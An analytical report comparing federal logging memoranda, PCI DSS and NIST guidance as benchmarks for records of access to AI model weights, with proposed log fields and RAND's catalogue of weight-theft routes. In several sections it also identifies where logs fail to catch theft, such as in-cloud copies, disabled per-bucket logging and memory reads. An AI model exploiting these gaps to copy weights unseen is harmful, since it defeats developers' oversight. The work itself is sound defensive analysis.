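# Federal and Payment-Card Logging Rules as Benchmarks for Records of Access to AI Model Weights

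## Model weights, access logs and the current status of each rule

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. There are often hundreds of billions of them, and anyone with a full copy can run the model. An access log is a computer system's record of who did what to which file, and when. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, say they log access to their weights, but no widely accepted standard specifies what those logs must contain.

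Logging rules exist for other assets. The US government gave its agencies a detailed set in 2021 and replaced it in May 2026. The payment-card industry requires businesses that handle card data to log access to it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes technical standards, has offered a general guide to log management since 2006. How far these rules and guidance carry over to weights depends on how weights are handled day to day and on who must obey each rule.

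### Why one copy is a complete loss

Model weights are stored as ordinary files. A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second network connection in under 15 minutes. Copying the files leaves the originals intact and the developer's service running, so it can go unnoticed. Anyone with a copy, suitable hardware and some engineering skill can run the model without the developer. The developer cannot cut off their access by suspending an account, recalling the file or making it expire, and further training can remove the model's safety behavior.

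A bank can cancel a stolen card and issue another, and the damage from a breach grows roughly with the number of cards taken. A developer can retire a stolen model and train a new one, but the thief still has the old one. A partial copy of a model is worth much less, because a model missing a large share of its weights will generally not work as intended. The amount of the weights that someone read therefore matters, as well as whether they read any.

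After a card breach, the log helps the bank work out which cards to cancel. Stolen weights can't be cancelled, but the log can still establish that the theft happened, which model was taken and through whose account. Someone watching the log closely enough can also catch the copying while it is under way.

### One checkpoint, from storage to chip

During model training, the training program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, to a storage service, usually split across many files. The program uses a workload identity, an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. If the developer has turned on write logging, the storage service records which identity wrote which files and when.

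The files are then stored encrypted on disk. Later, a serving program, the software that answers users' queries, starts up and requests the files. The storage service checks the program's identity and permissions, sends the data and, if the logging setting is on, logs the read.

In a common arrangement, what arrives is still encrypted. To open it, the program sends a request to a key-management service, a separate system that guards the master key and uses it to unlock the key for these particular files. That service keeps a log of its own. (Some storage services do the decryption themselves before sending anything. The key service can still log the request, but the serving program never touches a key.)

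Finally, the program moves the readable weights through the machine's main memory into accelerator memory (the memory on a GPU or similar chip), where they stay while the model runs. Neither the storage log nor the key log records this step. The operating system may have logged that a process started, but little else.

One routine load therefore creates entries in at least two logs and leaves a readable copy of the weights in a place that neither log covers. An engineer who copied the same checkpoint to a laptop would create much the same entries, but under a personal account. If the engineer used the serving program's credentials, the entries might differ only in the network address.

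A weight-access record is any log entry showing that a person, program or machine read, copied, moved, decrypted or deleted weights. These records are most useful to outside reviewers, such as auditors or regulators, who check a developer's security claims but don't work for the developer. If a developer claims that only twelve employees can read its final checkpoint, a reviewer can compare that claim with the list of accounts that read it last quarter. Each entry shows only that an account performed an operation on a named object at a recorded time. It doesn't show who was using the account or what happened to the data afterwards. An empty log is even weaker evidence, because it helps only if the reviewer has reason to believe that every route to the weights is logged and that nobody has removed entries.

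### The federal memoranda

The federal logging rules grew out of the investigation of a breach revealed in 2020. Intruders had planted malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software and used it to enter several federal agencies. Several agencies lacked the logs they needed to investigate, according to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026). President Biden's Executive Order 14028 of May 2021 called for new logging requirements, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, issued them on August 27, 2021.

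The result was a memorandum known as M-21-31, which Young (2021) titled *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* and addressed to the heads of all executive departments and agencies. It covered systems on agencies' own premises and those hosted for them by third parties such as cloud providers, but exempted national security systems. Most of its 44 pages are a table that lists, for each type of log, the data to collect, a criticality level from 0 to 3 (0 being the most useful for detecting threats) and a retention period. Four event logging tiers graded agencies on how much of the table they had put into practice. The cloud entries include storage file access logs, with file hashes, and changes to key management. These entries are the closest any of the federal documents comes to naming the two services in the checkpoint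 sequence.

On May 22, 2026, OMB rescinded M-21-31 with immediate effect and replaced it with M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026). Vought credited the old memorandum with improving agencies' basic capabilities but wrote that some of its requirements had proved "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies." His only example was the retention of vast quantities of log data without clear utility.

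There is some support for this. Federal News Network reported that the data had become expensive to keep and that agencies needed new tools, including machine learning, to make sense of it. It also cited a December 2023 report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, in which agencies said that staff shortages, technical problems with event logging and limits on sharing threat information were holding back their preparations for cyber incidents. Those complaints overlap with OMB's on feasibility, but they are not claims that the logs were useless.

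M-26-14 replaces the long table with two objectives. The first is continuous event monitoring, in which a team, normally a security operations center (SOC), watches activity in real time and responds to whatever looks wrong. The second is threat hunting, investigation, response and forensics (THIRF), which concerns working out what happened after a known or suspected break-in. A short appendix sets minimum requirements, including accurate timestamps, shorter retention periods than before, and logs good enough to determine which identity performed an operation and which items someone accessed, modified or destroyed. Beyond that minimum, each agency plans its logging around its own risks. The memorandum applies to every information system that an agency owns or operates, or that a third party operates on its behalf, except national security systems and certain systems of the Defense Department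 and the intelligence agencies.

Vought gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cybersecurity agency, 90 days to work out the details in a Logging Reference Architecture (LRA). In CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging*, Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, criticized the order of events. Leiserson, who had worked in the Biden White House's cyber office, said that the government was moving from a rule to nothing and that agencies would have a reason not to budget for logging for six months or more. "Nothing" overstates it a little, since the May memorandum contained new minimum requirements. He had a point on timing, because every deadline for agencies in M-26-14 runs from the release of the LRA.

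CISA (2026) published the LRA on August 20, the ninetieth day. Agencies have until November 18 to submit their logging plans, so as of early October 2026 the new regime has mostly not been implemented. M-26-14 requires agencies to follow the LRA, which makes it more binding than its name suggests, though it leaves much to each agency's judgment. Edwards (2026), in *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture*, describes the LRA as covering the collection, transport, storage, access and validation of log data across identity, endpoint, network, application and cloud systems.

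Much of the LRA is about whether logs are usable. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA cautions that a log source can be fully connected and still fail in a real incident, because the data arrives late, lacks key details or has been reduced to summaries. The warning also applies to model weights, since an investigator could not tell from a daily total of 4,000 reads from a storage area which checkpoint somebody took.

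The LRA also has a part on AI systems. Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, lists what agencies should log there: user prompts, system prompts, model outputs, the decisions and actions of AI agents, and model lineage (roughly, where a model came from). His list concerns how a model behaves in use and includes no record of who read or copied the weights file. Barmettler writes for Swish, a contractor that sells assessments of readiness for M-26-14, so his summary is no substitute for CISA's text.

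### The payment-card standard

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a private standard for protecting the card data that passes through merchants, processors and banks worldwide. In 2006, American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded the council that maintains it. No government agency enforces the standard, but merchants must accept it as a condition of taking cards. ComplianceHub.wiki, a compliance reference site, describes it as a contractual obligation controlled by the card brands and the acquiring banks, which process card payments for merchants.

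PCI DSS version 4.0.1 is in force. The PCI Security Standards Council set December 31, 2024 as the retirement date for version 4.0, and 51 newer requirements that had a grace period became compulsory on March 31, 2025. The standard may be revised at some point. Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security* (2026), a security vendor's page updated on September 21, notes that the Council took comments on the standard from June 3 to July 20, but still treats 4.0.1 as the operative version. The Council does too. Malone (2026), in *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*, announced a new companion document to that version on July 23, after the comment period had closed.

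*Requirement 10*, an unofficial online copy of the payment-card logging rule, gives the rule's full title as "Log and Monitor All Access to System Components and Cardholder Data." It explains that without activity logs, finding the cause of a compromise is difficult if not impossible. The rule covers the activity of employees, contractors, vendors and other third parties, but not cardholders. Customers who send prompts to an AI model are a fair counterpart to cardholders, because they use the weights without reading them.

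PCI DSS covers the cardholder data environment, meaning the systems that store, process or transmit card data, and anything that can affect the security of those systems. A developer that sells subscriptions by card is very likely already subject to the standard for its billing systems. The standard does not cover the developer's checkpoint storage unless that storage is connected to the billing systems in a way that puts card data at risk.

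### NIST's guide

The oldest of the texts is Special Publication 800-92, *Guide to Computer Security Log Management*, which NIST released in final form on September 13, 2006. NIST wrote it under the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002, which made the agency responsible for security guidance to the rest of the government. In the abstract, NIST describes the guide as practical help with building and running log management across an organization, and adds that it is not a step-by-step manual. Private organizations may follow it voluntarily.

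A revision of SP 800-92 has been pending for three years. NIST (2023) issued a draft of Revision 1 on October 11 of that year and closed the comment period on November 29. As of April 2026, its publication page listed nothing later than the draft. NIST's *Log Management* (2021), a project page last updated in November 2025, says staff are still working through the comments. A final version does not seem to have come out over the summer. Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*, a legal commentary from August 2026, criticizes the lack of a meaningful update to SP 800-92 in two decades.

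Finishing NIST's revision may not help much with logging access to model weights, because NIST has narrowed the new text to planning and put log technology and the use of log data outside its scope. M-21-31 directed the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, to build the memorandum's requirements into the next revision, and NIST acknowledges that M-21-31 informed the draft. OMB has since rescinded the memorandum, and presumably that instruction lapsed too.

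### Using rules that do not apply

None of these rules covers a private developer's weights as such. The two memoranda and the LRA bind federal agencies, PCI DSS applies to systems that handle card data, and SP 800-92 binds no private company. A developer that runs a model for an agency may be subject to federal logging terms indirectly, through the government's authorization process for cloud services, but that process covers only the service the agency buys. A company could store its most capable model with logging switched off and breach none of the five documents, as long as no agency system or card data was involved.

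These rules can still serve as benchmarks, and people already use the newer ones that way. CISA encourages critical infrastructure operators and state and local governments to measure their own logging against the LRA. In the Mondaq commentary, a lawyer expects M-26-14 to become a likely reference point for reasonable care in the private sector, but cites no court or regulator that has adopted it. If that forecast comes true, a developer that compares itself with the current federal rule will be using a much less specific one than the rule OMB withdrew.

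M-21-31 belongs in the comparison mainly because it has the most detailed list of what to record of any of the federal texts, and a reviewer can check a developer's logs against it line by line. OMB objected to the volume and cost of logging across whole agencies, where the table covered domain-name lookups, web browsing, email filtering and much else. Vought did not claim that the entries recorded the wrong things.

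A log of access to weights alone would be tiny by comparison. If 10,000 servers each loaded a model once a day from 100 files, they would generate a million read entries. At a kilobyte per entry, that is one gigabyte a day, or less than 400 gigabytes a year. Storage cost is hardly an objection at that size. The other half of OMB's complaint, about data without clear utility, is harder to dismiss, because nearly all of the entries would record serving programs doing their normal work. Adding the network and process logs that show where the data went after each read would also push the volume back toward the levels that the agencies could not manage.

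## Which events must be logged and what each entry must contain

Storage services, key services and operating systems can record nearly everything that happens to a file, but many of their logging settings are off by default. A logging rule therefore has to specify which events to log and what each entry must contain. M-21-31 lists log types, PCI DSS lists events around protected data, and M-26-14 lists questions that an agency must be able to answer from its logs. The draft revision of SP 800-92 leaves the choice to each organization.

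### Log types, events and questions

Young arranged the table in M-21-31 by technology, with rows for Windows, Linux, firewalls, databases, email filters and three large cloud providers, among others. An agency finds the row for each technology it runs and turns on the logs listed there. For weights in cloud storage, the main row is the general one for cloud environments. Most of that row covers changes to settings, because Young reasoned that customers' own misconfigurations cause nearly all successful attacks on cloud services. Storage file access logs come near the end, and everything in the row has criticality level 0, the top priority.

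Organizing a rule by technology means that the same event is treated inconsistently. The row for Amazon's cloud lists the access logs of S3, its storage service. The Google row includes an instruction to turn on logging of data reads and writes. The row for Microsoft's Azure lists no storage log, so an agency using Azure would have to rely on the general cloud row.

A developer that built its own storage system would fall outside the cloud rows. The closest match is the row for commercial and custom applications, which includes file and object access, but only at level 2. The Linux row includes file access at level 0, but on a storage server that log would mostly show the storage software reading its own disks and would not name the researcher who sent the request.

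The payment-card rule starts from the data. Under requirement 10.2.1 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), logs must be active for all system components and cardholder data. Seven sub-requirements then name what the logs must capture:

- 10.2.1.1: all individual user access to cardholder data
- 10.2.1.2: every action by an individual with administrative access
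- 10.2.1.3: all access to the logs themselves
- 10.2.1.4: all invalid access attempts
- 10.2.1.5: all changes to identification and authentication credentials, including new accounts and raised privileges
- 10.2.1.6: every start, stop or pause of a log
- 10.2.1.7: creation and deletion of system-level objects

Only the first of these mentions card data. If you replace "cardholder data" with "model weights", the sentence works as a rule for weights and applies equally to a cloud service, a home-built storage cluster and a laptop.

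Substituting weights for cardholder data requires a definition of weights. The Council defines cardholder data as, at a minimum, the full card number, which is easy to recognize. Weights are harder to define because they can change form. A developer may store a compressed version at a quarter of the original size that still runs well, or a small file of adjustments that is useless without the base model. A rule for weights would have to state which of these count, and the compressed version clearly should.

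A sign-in log won't satisfy sub-requirement 10.2.1.1. *Requirement 10*, which comes with Microsoft's notes on how its identity service Entra ID fits the standard, marks it "Not applicable" to Entra ID. Entra ID can record that a researcher signed in, but the storage service has to record which file the researcher then opened.

Vought took a third approach in M-26-14. Agencies must collect logs that support eleven activities, lettered (a) to (k). Six of them bear directly on weights:

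- (a) determining the identity that performed an operation
- (b) determining source and destination network addresses, with ports, protocols and session details
- (c) identifying which items someone accessed, modified or destroyed
- (d) identifying actions that change privilege levels
- (h) detecting anomalous activity by systems or users
- (i) determining the quantity and types of data affected during an incident

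The other five concern changes to equipment, warnings from security tools, known signs of compromise, the route an attacker took, and automatic alerts.

None of this depends on a product name or a storage arrangement, so it should remain applicable longer than M-21-31's table, but it is harder to check. An auditor can confirm that a log type is switched on by looking at a setting. To confirm that the logs support activity (c), the auditor would need something like a drill, such as picking a checkpoint and having the developer list every account that read it in July. The drill is a fair test of that checkpoint but gives less assurance about the others, particularly any that the auditor doesn't know about.

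### The planning steps in NIST's draft

*Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), the draft revision of SP 800-92, describes a four-stage planning procedure. An organization reviews its current logging, defines the state it wants to reach, documents the gaps and their root causes, and writes a plan to close them.

Taking stock of logging means updating five inventories: the types of log source, the equipment that carries and stores logs, the uses of the logs, the requirements that apply, and the staff roles involved. For model weights, the sources would include the storage service, the key service, the serving machines and researchers' workstations. The first inventory should list standard logging configurations and every exception to them, such as an unlogged storage area for experimental checkpoints. The requirements inventory would consist mostly of the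 developer's own policies and any standards it has chosen to follow.

To define the target state, the organization first forecasts changes, such as a new kind of computing device or a move to cloud storage. It then works through a list of decisions about generating logs:

1. For each type of source, decide whether logging is required, recommended, not recommended or prohibited.
2. Decide which events each source must, should, should not or must not log.
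3. Decide which details to record for each type of event.
4. Check whether the log might capture sensitive data, such as passwords, private keys or access tokens.

Seven further decisions include how often to log each type of event and what to do when log generation fails. Separate steps cover storage, access and disposal.

Scarfone and Souppaya deliberately recommend no default answers for any of these, because logging needs vary widely between organizations and change often. They also caution that more log data is not necessarily better, and they want every log to have a purpose. The draft was released with a question to commenters, on behalf of OMB and CISA, about whether to add guidance on judging how purposeful different kinds of logs are. That guidance would have helped with OMB's later complaint about data without clear utility.

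The draft does not require any particular event to be logged, so a developer could complete all four stages and decide that reads of its weights need no log. The developer would still have produced documents that an outside reviewer could request, including a list of sources and a stated target for each. A reviewer who found storage reads marked "not recommended" would at least know whom to question.

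### Five events under each rule

The table below lists five events that someone investigating a stolen checkpoint would want to see, with the closest provision in each rule. Only M-21-31 ranks its log types, while the other two rules require everything they list.

| Event | M-21-31 (criticality level) | PCI DSS 4.0.1 | M-26-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serving program reads weights | Storage file access logs (0) | 10.2.1.1, if a program counts as an "individual user" | (a), (c) |
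| A researcher copies a checkpoint | Storage file access logs (0); on the researcher's own machine, transfers to external media or remote hosts (0) | 10.2.1.1 | (a), (b), (c), and (i) in an incident |
| A program or person uses a decryption key | Not named; cloud API activity logs (0) would probably include it | Not named; 10.2.1.2 if an administrator does it | (a), and (c) if a key counts as an item |
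| Someone changes a storage permission | Changes to environment policies; privileged role changes (0) | 10.2.1.2 if an administrator does it; 10.2.1.5 if it raises an account's privileges | (d) |
| Someone switches logging off | Changes to logging policies (0) | 10.2.1.6 | Not named; (h) at best |

The row for decryption keys is the weakest. Young listed changes to key management, such as creating or deleting a key, but not the use of an existing key. An agency on Amazon's cloud would still get records of key use, because Amazon's key service logs decryption requests in CloudTrail, which the Amazon row requires. Elsewhere, whether an agency kept these records would depend on how broadly it read "API Activity Logs."

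Key use should have its own log entry so that investigators can compare it with the storage log. Normally a program reads a checkpoint and requests the key at about the same time. If someone reads the files and no key request follows, they may have taken encrypted copies for later. A key request with no matching read is more worrying because it suggests someone is opening a copy they obtained another way. Neither mismatch proves theft. Serving programs often keep an unlocked key for a while and reuse it, so a developer would have to know how its own software handles keys before drawing conclusions.

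The row on permissions has a less obvious gap. An administrator can give a colleague access to a checkpoint by raising the privileges of the colleague's account, which PCI DSS requirement 10.2.1.5 explicitly covers, or by adding the account to the storage area's access list. The second method changes no account or credential, so 10.2.1.5 arguably doesn't apply. Requirement 10.2.1.2 still covers the change if an individual administrator makes it, because it applies to everything that person does. It doesn't cover the same change made by an automated deployment program, which is how large developers manage much of their cloud storage. Activity (d) in M-26-14 is broad enough to cover both cases.

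M-26-14 is the only one of the three rules that does not list switching off logs as an event to record. The Council explains that intruders commonly turn off or pause logging before they do anything else, and that the start of a new log can be a sign that somebody stopped the old one. An agency might notice the gap through activity (h), anomalous behavior, but only if someone had set an alert for missing entries. The omission is more serious for cloud storage, where an administrator can often disable read logging for a single storage area while all other logs keep running.

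Failed attempts should also be logged. In 10.2.1.4, the Council is concerned with password guessing, since repeated failures may show that someone is trying to break in. For weights, the useful failures to log are refused reads. An account that tries forty storage areas in ten minutes and is refused access to all of them has taken nothing, but the security team should contact its owner.

### Cloud storage at level 0, containers at levels 2 and 3

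Developers commonly serve models from containers. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run and keeps it isolated from other programs on the same machine. M-21-31 gives container logs a much lower priority than cloud storage logs:

| Log type in M-21-31 | Criticality level |
|---|---|
| Cloud storage file access | 0 |
| Container supply chain (where images come from and where they run) | 1 |
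| Container image, engine and operating system | 2 |
| Container cluster and pod events | 3 |

Suppose an intruder gets into a serving container and uses it to fetch a checkpoint and send the files elsewhere. The read from storage is a level 0 event, but it looks like an ordinary load because it comes from the right program on the right machine. The intrusion would show in the commands the intruder ran inside the container, which belong to level 2, and in the requests to the cluster's control software that let the intruder in, which may belong to level 3. An agency that had met only the level 0 requirements could have a record of the read but not of those commands and requests.

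Two other level 0 rows partly make up for this. Network flow logs would show a large outgoing transfer if it stood out from other traffic. Containers on a Linux machine also share that machine's operating system, where M-21-31 requires logs of file access and new processes. A developer that runs its own machines can therefore use those logs to see much of what happens in its containers, though matching each process to its container takes some work. A developer that rents a managed container service may not have access to the underlying machine's logs.

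The level 0 rows for ordinary operating systems include transfers of data to "External Media or Remote Hosts," but the container row includes only external media. Remote hosts would seem more relevant to containers, since people don't plug portable drives into containers in a data center. The omission may be an accident. The container row also lists PowerShell commands and registry access, which are specific to Windows, so it looks like a trimmed copy of the Windows row.

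Young designed the ranking for whole agencies, where containers ran all sorts of minor applications. It makes little sense for a machine that loads frontier weights. A developer using M-21-31 as a benchmark should treat the container logs from those machines as level 0 and leave the rest of the ranking alone. That would also keep the extra volume down. (None of this covers someone who takes the weights from memory once the program has loaded them.)

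### A sample entry for a copied checkpoint

Suppose the developer of the one-terabyte model stores its final checkpoint as 100 files of 10 gigabytes each. When a researcher downloads the whole checkpoint to a workstation, the storage service writes 100 entries, one per file. The table shows what one entry might look like, with invented values, and which rules name each field.

| Field | Sample value | M-21-31 minimum fields | PCI DSS 10.2.2 | M-26-14 |
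|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2026-10-01, 02:14:07.312 UTC | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Account | researcher-17 | "Where appropriate" | Yes | Yes (a) |
| Operation | Download file | Command, "where appropriate" | Yes | Implied by (c) |
| Result | Success | Yes | Yes | No |
| Source address | 10.20.4.17 | Yes | Yes, as origin | Yes (b) |
| Destination address | 10.30.0.5 | Yes | No | Yes (b) |
| Device | workstation-0482 | Yes | No | No |
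| Session | 77f1-c2 | Yes | No | Yes (b) |
| Response time | 8.2 seconds | Yes | No | No |
| Object | model-a/final/part-042 | No | Yes | Yes (c) |
| Bytes moved | 10,000,000,000 | No | No | Implied by (i) |

The minimum fields in M-21-31 mainly describe the network connection. They include IPv4 and IPv6 addresses, the device, the session and the autonomous system number, which identifies the network that a connection came from. That number would help in records of access to model weights because it distinguishes a download inside the company from one over a home internet connection. The minimum fields do not include the file name or the amount of data transferred.

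Logs may still record those two details. The typed command, if the system logs it, will often contain the file name. The general cloud row also lists "File, File Hashes" next to storage access logs. A file hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and a developer can use it to recognize a checkpoint that has been renamed, but not one that has been compressed or retrained. Bytes received and sent appear in the row for load balancers, the machines that spread incoming requests across servers. Amazon's storage access logs also routinely include bytes sent. An agency could therefore comply with M-21-31 and have both details, but only because of the technology it chose, since the minimum list requires neither.

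PCI DSS 10.2.2 is shorter and closer to what a weight-access record needs. Every entry must contain the user's identification, the type of event, the date and time, success or failure, the origin, and the name of the affected data, component, resource or service. AWS's *Event attributes*, logging guidance for software built on Amazon's cloud, also recommends recording the name of the affected resource, along with any tags assigned to it. Tags would be helpful for weights because an outside reviewer would learn little from a file name like "part-042", whereas a tag could identify the file as part of a particular model's final checkpoint.

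Requirement 10.2.2 has no field for the amount of data read. With card data, the number of records is usually what matters, and a log that names each record gives that number. With weights, software can read a small part of a large file. An engineer checking a checkpoint's format might read the first megabyte of each of its 100 files, or about one ten-thousandth of the model, while someone stealing the checkpoint would read all of it. In both cases the log would contain 100 successful reads of the same files by a named account, and a reviewer with only the 10.2.2 fields would have only the timestamps to tell them apart.

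The response time in M-21-31's list would help estimate how much data was sent. At 10 gigabits per second, sending 10 gigabytes takes eight seconds, while sending a megabyte takes about a thousandth of a second. But the response time sets only an upper limit on the amount, because a slow connection can take eight seconds to send very little data. Recording the number of bytes is simpler and gives the exact amount.

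Activity (i) in M-26-14 comes closest to requiring a byte count. Vought asks for logs from which an agency can determine the quantity of data affected during an incident, which is hard to do for a partial read of a checkpoint without a byte count. But an agency might read this as a job for investigators once an incident has begun, when it is too late to add the field to earlier entries.

A byte count won't reveal that someone copied a checkpoint within a cloud storage service. These services let a user copy a file from one storage area to another without downloading it, so almost no data travels to the user's machine. For such a copy, the entry needs the file's size and the name of the new location. The "destination address" in the table wouldn't help, since it is only the address of the storage service that received the request.

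Young's list of fields in M-21-31 includes "Additional headers," the technical details that accompany a web request. These can include the access token that authorizes the request, and anyone who reads a live token in the log may be able to use it to fetch the weights. Scarfone and Souppaya name access tokens among the sensitive data that an organization should check its logs for, and the Council similarly advises storing only essential information in logs. A developer that adopts the federal list should log only the headers it needs and exclude anything that works as a credential.

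### People, programs and AI agents

The sample entry names a researcher, but most reads of weights come from programs. PCI DSS 10.2.1.1 covers "all individual user access," and it is unclear whether a serving program is an individual user.

The text better supports the narrow reading, that the phrase means people. The PCI Security Standards Council's glossary describes application and system accounts as not typically used by an individual, and its guidance on managing such accounts contrasts them with "individual user accounts." The Council includes programs explicitly elsewhere. WithPCI's *7.3.2 The access control system(s) is configured to enforce permissions*, a page on a site that republishes the standard, has a requirement on permissions for "individuals, applications, and systems." WithPCI's *8.2.1 All users are assigned a unique ID* gives the objective of that requirement as making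 all actions by all users attributable to an individual, which is hard to apply to a serving program that restarts itself.

Two parts of the standard support the broader reading. The glossary's entry for "account" includes accounts that identify a process, and the stated objective of the parent requirement, 10.2.1, is to record all activities affecting system components and cardholder data, without specifying who performs them. An assessor could hold a company to the broader reading, but the company could defend the narrow one, and its log might then omit every automated read.

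For weights, that would leave out the workload identity, the account a thief would most like to use. It has permission to read the final checkpoint and does so thousands of times a day without raising suspicion. A single automated read is rarely interesting, but investigators need a record of normal reads to recognize an unusual one.

The Council does have a good rule for people who use a program's account. Requirement 8.6.1, compulsory since March 2025, covers interactive login, where a person signs in to an application or system account as if it were an ordinary user account. The company must prevent this except in exceptional circumstances. When it happens, the company must limit the time, document the reason, get management's approval, confirm the person's identity beforehand, and make sure every action is attributable to an individual. An engineer who needs to repair a serving machine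 by hand could work under these conditions without much trouble, and the log would record who was using the program's account.

It offers less protection against someone who steals the program's credentials and uses them from other software, because that person never asks for approval. The Council's accompanying advice to limit the machines on which such an account can work is more useful here. A read by the serving identity from any other machine should then fail, and the refused attempt would have its own entry under 10.2.1.4.

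AI agents complicate this further. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, running commands and opening files. Developers use agents in their own research and engineering, which can include work on checkpoints. The information in the log depends on which account the agent uses.

Some developers may let an agent work under the account of the researcher who started it. The entry then names a person, so it meets 10.2.1.1 on any reading, but it would mislead a reviewer into concluding that the researcher opened the checkpoint. The researcher may have asked for something quite different and not known that the agent opened any weights.

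A developer could instead run all its agents under one platform account. If 10,000 agents shared the account and each opened 50 files a day, the log would gain half a million entries a day under the same name. On the narrow reading, 10.2.1.1 would not require any of them. Requirement 8.6.1 wouldn't apply either, since the Council defines interactive login as something a person does. Activity (a) in M-26-14 does apply, because it covers the identity that performed an operation, whether or not that identity is a person. But the identity recorded would be the platform's, which is of little use for finding the one agent that copied a checkpoint.

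It is better to give each agent run its own identity and record who or what started it. Because agents can start other agents, each entry should identify the run that made the request and include enough information to trace that run back to a person. The person's name shows whose task it was but not whether they intended the read, so a reviewer should assess intent separately.

M-21-31 predates the use of agents of this kind, yet it handles programs better than the payment-card standard does. One level 0 row requires the "User or System Account" behind an event. At the highest tier, agencies also had to monitor the behavior of "all user and non-user accounts." Both phrases cover an agent's account, but neither requires the agent to have its own.

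### Verdicts on each provision

The payment-card events and fields are the best base for a rule on weight-access records because they apply wherever the data goes. The federal texts are more useful as supplements, with M-21-31 used to check settings and M-26-14 to test whether the resulting logging works.

| Provision | Verdict for weights | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 10.2.1.1, access to data | Adopt as the core rule | Cover reading, copying, moving, decrypting and deleting, by any person, program or AI agent |
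| PCI DSS 10.2.1.2, administrators | Adopt | Include programs with administrative rights |
| PCI DSS 10.2.1.3, access to logs | Adopt | None |
| PCI DSS 10.2.1.4, invalid attempts | Adopt | State that refused reads count |
| PCI DSS 10.2.1.5, credentials | Adopt | Add permissions set on storage areas and on keys |
| PCI DSS 10.2.1.6, stopping logs | Adopt | State that it applies to each storage area separately |
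| PCI DSS 10.2.1.7, system-level objects | Of little use | A checkpoint is data, so 10.2.1.1 should cover its deletion |
| PCI DSS 10.2.2, fields | Adopt | Add bytes moved, file size, the new location of a copy, and the agent run with its starter |
| PCI DSS 8.6.1, people using program accounts | Adopt | None, but it does not solve the problem of agents |
| M-21-31, general cloud row | Use as a checklist of settings | Add key use, and apply it to storage that the developer built itself |
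| M-21-31, container rows | Priority too low | Treat as level 0 on machines that load weights |
| M-21-31, minimum fields | Use for network details only | Make the account mandatory, and keep credentials out of logged headers |
| M-26-14, eleven activities | Use as the basis for drills | Add the switching off of logs, and require byte counts before any incident |
| SP 800-92 draft, planning steps | Use for the inventory of sources and exceptions | Supply the events and fields from elsewhere |

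## Routes to the weights that the rules do not name

The events and fields listed in the payment-card rules apply wherever protected data goes, but a record exists only if some system detects the access and logs it. The storage and key services are no longer involved once a program has loaded the weights, and someone who carries a disk out of the building may never have contacted either service.

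The US research organization RAND (2024) listed 38 ways of stealing model weights, in nine categories. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies, and looked for real attacks of each kind. They kept a method if they found a real case, if several experts vouched for cases that aren't public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. The last column below is an inference from how storage logs work and is not part of RAND's list.

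| RAND's category | Methods | Example | What the storage log would probably show for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting a software flaw that has no fix yet | A read by whichever program the intruder took over |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee out of a password | A read by a real account |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Forging sign-in tokens | A read by an account that may never have signed in |
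| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy | Nothing, if the copy is outside the logged storage |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers | Nothing |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Tapping a cable | Nothing |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Getting into the server room | Nothing |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Using a vendor's access | A read, if the vendor works through the storage service |
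| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee | A read by an authorized person |

RAND's categories describe how an attacker gets in. This section instead orders the routes by where the weights are when someone copies them, from memory to discarded hardware, because that location has more effect on what a log can record.

RAND also proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level has measures meant to stop a stronger class of attacker, from amateurs at SL1 to top-priority operations by the most capable states at SL5. Even at SL1, a developer logs which account accessed the weights and when. At SL2, it also records interactions with any code that can access the weights and with settings that affect the weights' security. RAND says the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. They are not binding, but several of the measures would fill gaps in the logging rules.

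### Memory after an authorized load

A serving program reads the weights in memory for every piece of text it generates, so logging all of these reads is not feasible. A workable rule would instead require logging whenever anything other than the serving program reads that memory.

The closest provision in M-21-31, in the Linux row, requires a record of each process that starts or ends. An investigator could see from that record that an unfamiliar program ran on a serving machine while the model was loaded, but not whether it read the model's memory. PCI DSS 10.2.1.2 covers an administrator who opens a debugging tool on the machine, but not an ordinary program that exploits a flaw.

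RAND gives the example of LeftoverLocals, a flaw affecting graphics chips that was revealed in January 2024. It let a malicious program extract another program's private data from the chip's memory, and RAND notes that this data might include model weights. An ordinary log from an affected machine would show an authorized load and two programs running normally.

An attacker can also use a side channel, inferring data from a machine's power use, sound or radio emissions. RAND reports that many people consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights this way, because the weights are so large and the leak so slow. But a decryption key is only about 32 bytes. A thief who got the key from a side channel would still need to read the encrypted files, and that read would appear in the storage log with no matching key request.

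Operating systems can log when one program attaches to another to inspect its memory. A rule for weights should require every machine that loads them to log these attachments, along with when each load starts and ends and which chips it uses. A reviewer could then work out where readable copies existed on a given day. These logs are easier to interpret if the machines do nothing else, and at SL3 RAND recommends keeping weights on machines that don't also run less secure software.

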